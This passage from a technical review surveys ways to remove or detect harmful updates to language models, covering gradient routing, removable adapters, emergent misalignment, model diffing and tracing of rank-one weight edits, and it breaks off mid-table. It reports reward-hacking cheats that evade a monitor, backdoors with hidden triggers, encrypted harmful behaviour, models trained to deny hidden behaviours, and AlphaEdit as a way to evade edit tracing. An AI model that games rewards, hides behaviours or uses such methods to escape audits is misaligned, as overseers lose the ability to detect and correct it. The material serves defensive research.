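As with the documents about the toxic plant, exact deletion misses any document left off the list. (One response is to reserve a region of the model for a whole topic instead of a list of documents.) When the list is incomplete, how the developer grouped the data matters a great deal. Twenty fraudulent pages scattered at random over ten shards would affect almost nine of them on average. If all twenty came from one website and the developer grouped the data by website, as in AdapterSwap, they would affect only one adapter, which the defender could withdraw without identifying every page.

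Even a complete list doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. Abdullah X deleted 400 of TOFU's 4,000 examples from the training of a small Llama model and matched the reference run exactly. The model's scores on the deleted examples were almost the same before and after the deletion. He draws no conclusion about forgetting, because he had not measured how much of the material the model had learned from the training. The result still illustrates why a defender who has proof of deletion must also ask the model the original question again.

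*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that training data with little or no effect on its own can make a model misbehave when combined with other, clean data. The resulting harm has no single source to delete. Checking each update separately before release would miss such a combination, and checking every pair among 1,000 updates would take 499,500 tests.

Bisection would still find a version where the harm appeared, but the update in that version might be the harmless half of the combination. Removing it would stop the behaviour but leave the other half in place, where it could combine with a similar update later. The defender should therefore also test the suspect update alone on the original base. If it does no harm there, some earlier update must be contributing.

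The designs differ in how much updates can combine. In S3T, each layer trains on top of the earlier layers and also on their data, so material from different slices can interact. AdapterSwap with one adapter per query keeps the groups apart in training and in use. A harmful combination could then form only within a group, or through text generated with one adapter earlier in the conversation and later processed with another. Merging the adapters removes this protection, even if the developer can still subtract each one exactly.

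## Model regions reserved for removable knowledge

A developer who can't list every harmful document may still be able to name their subject, such as virology. Some training methods reserve part of a network for that subject so that the developer can delete that part later. Most experiments with these methods concern training before release, but they are relevant to slots and adapters because they measure how much of the knowledge meant for one region ends up elsewhere.

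### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training works backwards from the loss L and computes how much each intermediate value v in the network affected it. Gradient routing multiplies each step of this calculation by a factor α, which the developer chooses for each training example:

∂L/∂v = Σᵤ α(v,u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

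Here u runs over the values that the network computes directly from v. When every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the learning signal along one path, so the example can't change weights that the signal reaches only through that path. The network still uses all its weights to make the prediction.

To remove a subject, the researchers add new neurons and train the model from scratch, using gradient routing to direct text on the subject to those neurons. They then delete the neurons and briefly train on other text to repair the damage. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, trying to remove stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more than data filtering, which discards the labelled stories and trains a new model on the rest. It kept this advantage after each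 model was retrained on 64 target stories. When all the target stories were labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the success with partial labels to an effect they call absorption. Once training on labelled examples has built useful features in the reserved region, the model also uses those features on similar unlabelled text. This reduces the prediction error on that text, so training is less likely to store the same knowledge in the other weights. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one entry of a model's internal representation. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

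In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts from the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model evidently used them for much more than virology. After 32 steps of repair training on web text and a short retraining on two of the biology texts, the increases fell to 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on web text.

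### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The developer reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 feed-forward neurons in every layer, out of 2,048 or 4,096 depending on the model. Training then depends on each example's label:

| Label of the example | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
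|---|---|---|
| Target subject | All | Reserved only |
| Other subject | Retained only (reserved weights set to zero) | Retained only |
| None | All | All |

For target text, the training program computes every gradient as usual, then sets the gradients of the retained weights to zero. The 2024 version instead blocked gradients at the neurons' outputs, which distorted the gradients of other weights and still let target text change some of the retained weights. During training on other subjects, the program temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

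*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that the more training steps used selective gradient masking, the less the model's representations of the target subject overlapped with those of other subjects. This side effect also helps with removal.

### Measuring leakage

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. To imitate labelling errors, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With 1% unlabelled, the model ended up almost as poor at Spanish as one that had never trained on Spanish stories. Its English was about as good as that of a model 80% of the way through training on filtered data.

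Their leakage measure converts whatever Spanish remains after deletion into an amount of training text. They trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the model with its region deleted. Leakage is this amount divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, it was

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

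With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every Spanish story that the filter misses. With a reserved region, leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish data was unlabelled.

Absorption probably explains these low figures. When the researchers turned off the masking and measured the gradients, Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights. But the retained weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

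Leakage is also an average over a whole language, so it doesn't show which facts leaked. Even a value of 0.007 amounts to nearly a million tokens, far more than a model would need to learn one dangerous procedure.

### The cost of a reserved region

In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and used labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier to target biology knowledge for removal. They measured each loss of ability as the percentage cut in an ordinary model's training compute that would cause the same loss. With selective gradient masking, the loss was about 5% on general knowledge and 99% on biology. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science it was 38%, compared with 7% for a filter that removed only biology articles and 67% for one that also removed articles on the related subjects.

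Even before the reserved region was deleted, the model did only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. The masking had therefore kept most of the biology out of the whole network, including the region, probably because the region was so small. A looser configuration reserved 256 neurons per layer and also let biology text change the embeddings and some output weights. On biology, it matched an ordinary model trained with 30% less compute before deletion and 88% less after it. A fair test of deletion has to score the model both with and without the region, because a low score afterwards may only mean that the model never learned the subject well.

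### Relearning tests

Shilov and colleagues then retrained the Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps until each did as well on biology as a model trained on everything. The comparison included RMU, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of unwanted text.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
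| Filter for biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter for biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

A weaker model may relearn more slowly just because it is weaker. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models started with equal general knowledge. The model trained with selective gradient masking then took about as long to relearn biology as the biology-filtered model. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

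The number of training steps needed to recover removed knowledge means little unless it is compared with the number other models need. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes edits meant to remove a single secret from a model. Training directly on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, wherever the edit was made, and the unedited model needed two. A model that had never seen such a short secret might learn it almost as quickly, so a defender would also want to test one.

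Knowing the region also helps a defender who retrains the weights instead of deleting them. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used masked gradients to write the personal details of invented people into known, randomly scattered weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then scored how accurately unlearning methods targeted those weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the main test, on email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though it had almost stopped the model from giving the addresses. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915. It also leaked the fewest deleted addresses after further training on other people's details. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method resisted this further training equally well.

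### Removable experts in a finished model

Most developers already have a trained model, with any hazardous knowledge spread through its weights. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move that knowledge into a removable part. Their four-step method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which have a router and experts like FlexOlmo's.

1. In each layer, the researchers find the eight experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. They copy these experts and scale down the originals.
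2. They train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the copies, while general text can use and change only the original experts. Extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies.
3. They delete the copies.
4. They apply RMU to the remaining experts to suppress what is left.

In four of the six experiments, the researchers set the copies' learning rate to zero. Those copies therefore held only what the original experts already contained, and the masking could not have moved anything into them.

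The table shows accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. Every case used the same finetuning, on 250 million tokens of general instructions without the life-science parts.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Copies deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same model after finetuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
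| Finetuned with the copies reattached, then deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU on the original model, then finetuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Deletion alone left most of the knowledge in place. The models lost only 16% to 35% of their score above chance, because masking controls where new learning goes but has little effect on what the other weights already hold. The choice of experts still mattered. When Jin and colleagues instead removed eight random original experts per layer from Intern-S2, accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 78.9%.

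RMU then brought the scores close to chance, but much of that drop was temporary. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, finetuning returned accuracy almost exactly to its level before RMU. The finetuning probably did not teach the models biology, since the same training raised the original Qwen3.5's accuracy by less than one point. More plausibly, it undid RMU's suppression, while the effect of the deletion lasted. In Gemma 4, part of the suppression also survived.

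Jin and colleagues emphasize the better results from finetuning with the copies attached. During that finetuning, the router sends related text to the copies, so removing them also removes much of what the model relearned. A developer can finetune this way before release, but somebody who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies. The fourth row is a better guide to what would happen if that person finetuned the model.

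The deletion and RMU together lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop, although they make up 15% of the questions.

### When only the memory changes

The dense weights are frozen in a model with slots or adapters, so leakage matters only when the defender wants to delete the harmful part of a memory and keep the rest.

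Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this on number puzzles, using a frozen 8-billion-parameter model with two adapters. The model had to return an answer and the program that checks it, so it could earn the reward by cheating. A monitor detected only the crudest cheat, which was replacing the check with one that always passes. Training on flagged attempts updated only a removable adapter, while training on all other attempts updated both. The researchers meant to keep the other adapter, and they also trained it alone on programming problems that offered no way to cheat.

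With both adapters attached, the model used the crude cheat in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the removable adapter reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. When the researchers trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts. When they instead penalized flagged attempts, the model learned a cheat that the monitor couldn't detect and used it in about 26% of attempts.

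This is encouraging for adapters but weak evidence for absorption, because the other cheats never became common during training, presumably since the crude one already earned the full reward. Ward and colleagues also warn that removing the adapter can remove useful skills it has learned, and that the method fails if what the adapter learns from flagged cheating doesn't carry over to unflagged cheating.

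Freezing the dense weights also doesn't remove what they already contain. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on general text alone, froze it, and added a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. When every document was labelled, detaching an adapter left the model with about as little knowledge of its subject as filtering the training data did. When they labelled only half the data, they trained the base model on the unlabelled documents too before freezing it. Without the adapters, that model did as well on the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. For a model trained from the start with removable modules and gradient routing, the figure was 60%.

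Few developers who add a memory to a released model will have a base as clean as Roland and colleagues' fully labelled one. A harmful write may then contain very little harmful content and only make knowledge already in the frozen weights accessible. In the REX experiments, training on general instructions with the life-science parts removed nearly doubled the cleaned Qwen3.5's score on hazardous biology. If the same training had been applied to an adapter, a defender who searched its data for biology would probably have found nothing suspicious. Detaching the adapter would suppress the answers again, but another harmless-looking update could bring them back.

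Relearning tests on a frozen model need the snapshot from before the write as a baseline. If the repaired model relearns the content faster than the snapshot, some of the write probably remains in the memory. If both relearn it equally fast, the removal may have been complete, and any unusual speed comes from the frozen weights.

If the write log includes source texts, the defender can also check whether related dangerous knowledge was already in the frozen weights. With the write in place, the defender asks the model related dangerous questions whose answers can't be found in the source text or worked out from it. If the model answers correctly and no other write supplied the answers, the frozen weights already held that knowledge.

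## Rank-one adapters that spread misaligned behaviour: reading a small update

Detaching an adapter stops the behaviour it caused, but a defender who wants to keep anything useful it learned must first find out what it learned. This should be easiest when the update is very small. Emergent misalignment is a difficult test, because even a rank-one adapter, the smallest possible, can make a model behave badly on subjects that were not in the adapter's training data.

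### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how 6,000 such examples can lead a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts.

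Researchers usually have another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least about 50 on coherence.

Turner and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, the smallest that LoRA allows. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter holds 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% of the number in the matrix itself. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, and misaligned answers again became much more common.

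The number of parameters in an update is therefore a poor guide to harm. The size of the stored values can mislead too, because LoRA multiplies an adapter's output by a fixed scaling factor. In this experiment the factor was 256, so a defender who looked only at the stored values would underestimate the change 256-fold.

Low rank may make the misalignment broader. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training low-rank adapters on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, while training all its weights on the same data did not. The comparison covers one model and one dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that a smaller update is safer.

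### Two directions to read

A layer with a rank-one adapter computes

Wx + s·b(a·x)

where s is the scaling factor. The dot product a·x is a single number that measures how far the input x points along the direction a. The layer multiplies b by this number and adds the result to its ordinary output. The direction a therefore determines when the adapter acts, and b determines what it adds. If a·x is zero, the adapter does nothing, and if it is negative, the adapter pushes the opposite way. By recording this one number for each token, a defender can see which words in a conversation activate the adapter.

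*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) applies the same reading to a larger adapter that uses only a few of its components at a time. Different pairs of A and B can have the same product, so the individual columns of an ordinary higher-rank adapter have no fixed meaning. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, convert each adapter to a standard form before a trained program predicts what it does. In a rank-one adapter, only the length and sign of the two directions are ambiguous.

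Larger adapters sometimes behave as if they had rank one. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that adapters added on a training example with those they added on a description of the Battle of Trafalgar. For nearly every task, the vectors lay almost along a single line.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues placed nine rank-one adapters in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and studied what each one contributed. Six contributed to misbehaviour in general, and two mainly affected answers on the subject of the training data.

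A direction is still a list of thousands of numbers. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) turn such a direction into text by training a copy of the model to write passages that make the original model's internal activations point the same way. A defender can check each passage by running it through the original model.

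They tested this on 48 rank-one adapters in Qwen3.6-27B. Each adapter made the model produce a short list of words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". The table shows how often the generated texts mentioned the trigger or at least one of the listed words.

| | Trigger is a word | Trigger is a three-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, read from a | 69% | 0% |
| Listed words, read from b | 85% | 21% |

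These figures use whichever sign of each direction worked better, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which sign that was. When the researchers included both signs, the share of texts naming a trigger word fell to 35%. The codes were probably harder because the model has a clear internal representation of Norway but not of the number 864.

### Removing the misaligned direction

A list of words is much easier to recognize than a general tendency to give bad advice. To study the tendency, Soligo and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between a model's average activations in misaligned and aligned behaviour. Nadaf reports that when Soligo's group removed this direction from the activations at every layer, one model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it at a single layer left the rate at 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on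 other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

However, the adapter writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the misaligned one, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. Removing the misaligned direction from the adapter's own output lowered the rate only from 17% to 13%. The later layers evidently transform what the adapter adds into the misaligned pattern, so a defender can't recognize the harm just by comparing b with a known bad direction.

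Removing a direction taken from one model can also make another model more misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice and measured a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Removing that model's own misaligned direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing a direction taken from a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

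The frozen weights may already contain most of what the adapter needs to produce misaligned behaviour. Nadaf had an unmodified model read identical text after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions. Adding these to the model's activations, without finetuning, produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. Blocking them during finetuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

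After training, three attempts to edit the tendency out of the weights failed, so a separate adapter has the advantage that it can be detached.

Watching the adapter during training doesn't reliably show when harmful behaviour appears. Turner and colleagues found an abrupt turn in the adapter's direction during training. Rao and colleagues alternated between risky and safe financial advice and saw such a turn in the first phase but not in later ones. They conclude that these internal signs do not consistently match changes in behaviour. A write log that records how far each update turned the adapter could therefore miss a harmful update.

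### Comparing the model before and after

Other methods compare the whole model's responses before and after an update, without interpreting the adapter's weights. The comparison can use two saved versions of the adapter, or the same model with the adapter attached and detached. A developer who trained all the weights can also use these methods if a copy of the earlier model exists.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 random texts. They subtracted the earlier model's activations from the later model's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences. The procedure then interprets the average difference in two ways:

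1. The model translates the difference into likely words. After training on false facts about baking, these included "culinary".
2. The program adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the finetuned model's activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the training taught it.

An AI agent used these results and up to five test prompts to guess what 33 finetuned models had learned. It identified at least the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 test prompts but no activation differences. Without any test prompts, the activation differences revealed bad training data or odd behaviour for three of the six emergently misaligned models.

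The method still worked when the earlier copy dated from before the model's chat training, so a defender may not need a snapshot taken just before the harmful write. It worked much less well when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. When half the data was ordinary text, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the level for identifying the broad subject. A daily adapter update from many users' conversations would probably resemble this mixture more than the data in a narrow experiment, so the defender should compare the closest versions available.

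Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, handle mixed data better and don't need internal activations. At each position in a sample of ordinary text, their program lists the tokens whose scores rose most after finetuning. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. This found more relevant tokens than activation differences at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part finetuning data. On models with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. The tokens can reveal that a model learned about cakes without revealing which claim about cakes is false. (Recovering a single edited fact from the weights requires other methods.)

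A comparison of two models may find a real difference but miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two comparison methods on models with known changes. Both detected a model that gave harmful advice, but neither detected that another had learned to assume its user was female, and they instead reported that its answers were shorter and poorer.

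Some comparison tools also show differences that the models don't have. A crosscoder learns one set of features, or recurring patterns, from the activations of two models to find features that only one model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some apparent differences come from how the crosscoder was trained. As a safeguard, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) ran its version on two identical models and found no meaningful difference. A defender can run the same check before trusting a comparison between a model and its updated version.

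### Why confinement can hide a write

Minder and colleagues attribute the readable traces to overfitting, in which the model learns to shift its activations in the same direction on all text. Removing that shift improved predictions on unrelated text for two of the three models they examined. The trace was therefore partly interference, which isolated memory is meant to prevent.

Using random text matters little for an adapter, because an adapter can act on every input. A write to memory slots may make almost no difference on random text, because the model rarely reads the slots that sparse memory finetuning changes when it processes ordinary text. Averaging over 10,000 random texts would dilute the few differences that did occur. Engram writes would be at least as hard to find this way.

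The defender should instead compare the two models on text that makes them read the changed slots, such as the source documents in the write log or phrases recovered from Engram's addresses. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

### Models that describe their own updates

A defender can also train the model to describe its own changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 rank-one adapters, each of which made the model mention a hidden topic after a secret code. They used 4,660 to train another adapter that makes a finetuned model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the remaining 100, a small Qwen model's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the second adapter and 1.21 without it. The method also worked on adapters of higher rank and, less consistently, on models finetuned in full.

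The same approach found none of the secret codes in 100 tests on each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that recognizing a trigger can be easier than working out what it is, much as a program can check a password without storing it in readable form. This failure and the 0% for codes in the direction-reading experiment suggest that a defender may learn what a backdoor does without learning how to activate it.

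The second adapter also did badly on kinds of update it had not been trained on. After training on hidden topics, it scored an average of 1.25 when describing updates that taught the model news stories.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) broadened the training to several kinds of planted behaviour and used a 70-billion-parameter model. They tested it on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models that have hidden bad behaviour and were trained to deny it. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model succeeded 59% of the time with their adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

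False reports are a serious weakness, because the adapter tends to describe behaviours from its own training set. Models that deliberately hid their abilities reported hiding them, or something similar, in 33.0% of responses, but comparable models that did not hide theirs also did so in 15.8%. A defender should therefore treat each report as a hypothesis and test it with the suspect update switched on and off.

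The adapter can also miss the reason behind many separate faults. One test model had learned to exploit biases in the scoring system used to train it. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 such behaviours, but never the overall aim of raising its score. The adapter was also less likely to reveal a behaviour already present in the model it was trained on. Two such behaviours were reported in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when they were added later. A developer would therefore do best to train the describing adapter on the released model, before any user-derived writes.

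A related tool answers questions about a model's activations instead of its training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that this tool did about as well as the activation-difference method at auditing misaligned finetunes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) warns that such tools often give vague or invented answers.

The methods have different requirements:

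| Method | What the defender needs | Does the update have to be separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the directions a and b | The adapter's weights and a tool that translates directions into text | Yes |
| Activation differences | Internal activations of both models | No |
| Diff Mining | Output scores of both models | No |
| Self-description | The changed model and many practice updates to the same original | No |

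The "yes" in the first row has an exception. If a developer has merged an adapter into the dense weights but kept a copy of the original weights, subtracting the original weights from the merged ones recovers the product BA, apart from rounding. For a rank-one update, a standard matrix decomposition then gives the directions a and b. Full finetuning usually changes thousands of directions, so the defender has far more than two to read.

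### When the training data look harmless

A write log that contains the source text may not reveal the harm either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. This can happen without deception. Li and colleagues worked with a dataset of unpopular tastes, in which the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it can also cause emergent misalignment.

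Encryption can hide the harm more completely. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answered encrypted harmful requests but behaved normally in plain language. Their training data was all either harmless or encrypted. The researchers used their describing adapter, and a program that condensed its answers into five guesses, to identify the harmful behaviour. This succeeded in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's answers showed that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but not that the requests had to be encrypted.

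Minder and colleagues examined a model that had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The log contained only numbers, but the activation differences produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking the model any questions.

The source text can still help the defender decide what to test. Li and colleagues found that misalignment is worst on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the data averaged −0.73. With isolated memory, the original model is always available, so a defender can run the logged text and a large set of prompts through it, then test the updated model on the closest prompts first. The defender should try several wordings of each prompt, because paraphrasing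 a question or adding a few random tokens can change how harmful the answer is. Distance did not reliably predict those changes.

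## Edits to dense weights traced and reversed without a log

When an edit to dense weights changes a single fact, it is often not hard to find and undo, contrary to what the case for isolated memory assumes. Researchers have identified the new answer and restored the old one from the altered weights alone, without a log, a saved copy or the text of the edit.

This is surprising, because a small change ought to be easy to miss. *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (2025) argues that edits are hard to detect and trace because they touch so few parameters. Advocates of confined updates argue the opposite, and the disagreement depends on whether the defender has the original weights for comparison. A defender who has them can see at once which matrix changed, while one who doesn't has to notice something odd among tens of millions of numbers. *Tracing and Reversing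 Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group as the position paper, attempts this harder task and assumes that the defender has only the edited model.

### How ROME writes a fact

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, short for rank-one model editing, in 2022. It treats one matrix W, in a feed-forward network in one of the model's middle layers, as a lookup table. When the model reaches the last token of a subject's name, the vector k that enters W acts as a key, and the product Wk is the value that the model retrieves. The editing program uses gradient descent to find a new value v* that makes the model give the desired answer. It then changes W so that the same key retrieves v*:

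W′ = W + uhᵀ, with h = C⁻¹k and u = (v* − Wk) / (hᵀk)

C is a covariance matrix computed from the keys of ordinary text, and its inverse limits how much the change affects the outputs for other keys. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*.

An edit to dense weights needs only one example. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers research on planted backdoors, notes that editing methods generally need orders of magnitude fewer examples than finetuning. The resulting weight change has the same form as a merged rank-one adapter.

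### Naming the new answer

Youssef and colleagues' tracing method, EditScope, trains a model to output the edited answer when it contains an edited matrix. The researchers made 600 training edits, each changing one fact. They put the edited matrices into the model one at a time, always gave it the same five meaningless tokens, and trained the other weights in the matrix's layer until the model produced the edited answer. Because the input never changes, only the matrix differs from one edit to the next.

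On new edits made with ROME or a refined version of it, EditScope's accuracy ranged from 88.5% on Qwen2.5 to 99.7% on GPT2-XL. It stayed above 85% on kinds of facts absent from its training. Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy mainly to overfitting. ROME makes the new answer far more probable than necessary, which leaves a strong trace in the matrix.

EditScope recovers only part of the edited fact. If an attacker edited a model to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, EditScope would probably recover "English", but not her name or that the edit concerned her mother tongue. A separate classifier predicted the kind of fact that was edited, such as a person's mother tongue. With two kinds to choose from, it was right in 92% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. With 30 kinds, where guessing would be right in about 4% of cases, it was right in 65%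 on GPT2-XL and 27% on Llama 3.

The defender also has to know which matrix to examine. In GPT2-XL, an edit pushes most of the matrix's rows in the same direction. This raised the average similarity between rows at least about 60-fold for every kind of fact tested, so the edited layer is easy to spot. In Llama 3, about half the rows move in one direction and half in the opposite direction, so row similarity doesn't help find the edited layer.

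The training edits also seem to have started from the clean matrix. A defender with no clean copy would need another way to make them, perhaps by editing the suspect model further.

### Removing the largest singular components

Youssef and colleagues' reversal method needs no training. It relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

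The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the size of each component, in descending order. An edit has to be strong to override what the model has already learned, so it should dominate the largest components. The defender deletes the k largest components and keeps the rest.

Deleting a matrix's largest singular component can remove an edit without recovering the old answer. For example, a matrix with 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has those three numbers as its singular values. An edit that adds 10 to the middle entry makes the diagonal 3, 12 and 1. Deleting the largest component then leaves 3, 0 and 1, which removes the original 2 along with the edit. If the edit had added only 0.5, the diagonal would be 3, 2.5 and 1, and deleting the largest component would remove the unrelated 3 and leave the edit in place. In a real matrix, the edit rarely lines up so neatly with one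 component, but the same two problems arise.

In GPT2-XL, the largest component nearly matched the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several components. The table shows the results for 310 ROME edits, as percentages of prompts.

| | Original answer restored, k = 1 | Original answer restored, k = 15 | Edited answer remains, k = 15 |
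|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1 | 93.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 5.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.9 | 62.6 | 24.5 |

The best value of k for each model gave 94.5%, 80.0%, 80.0% and 62.9%, so a defender who always deleted 15 components would have done nearly as well.

On GPT-J, about 19% of the prompts produced neither the edited answer nor the original one. Some of these failures are harmless, because the score counts only an exact match on the next token, and "footballer" fails where the original model wrote "soccer player". An answer can also pass when only its first word matches the original. The original Llama 3 continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and the repaired model passed with "for the New York Jets".

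The deletion did little other damage to Llama 3, which performed about as well on six language and knowledge tests with 15 components deleted as it had with the edit in place. Deletion can also help detect an edit. When the researchers varied the number of deleted components from 0 to 15, GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations of unrelated Wikipedia text with an edited matrix and 1.37 with a clean one.

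### Methods that leave a weaker trace

ROME changes one matrix, but newer editing methods change several. MEMIT spreads its edits over neighbouring layers and can write thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit also restricts its changes to directions that the preserved knowledge does not use.

EditScope found the edited answer for 91% of MEMIT edits on Qwen2.5 and 66% on Mistral-7B. For AlphaEdit edits, the rate was below 3% on both models tested. An attacker who expects this kind of tracing can therefore avoid it by using AlphaEdit, which is also public.

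Deleting singular-value components still works against AlphaEdit, but the defender has to delete far more of them. Recovery peaked at 475 deleted components per matrix in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, where a matrix has at most 4,096. The test of general abilities used only 15 deletions, so it doesn't show whether a model keeps those abilities after losing half the components in several matrices. It is also unclear how a defender would choose the number of deletions without knowing the original answers.

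Large numbers of edits made surprisingly little difference. The table gives the highest percentage of original answers restored.

| | One edit | 1,000 edits at once | 1,000 edits in batches of 100 |
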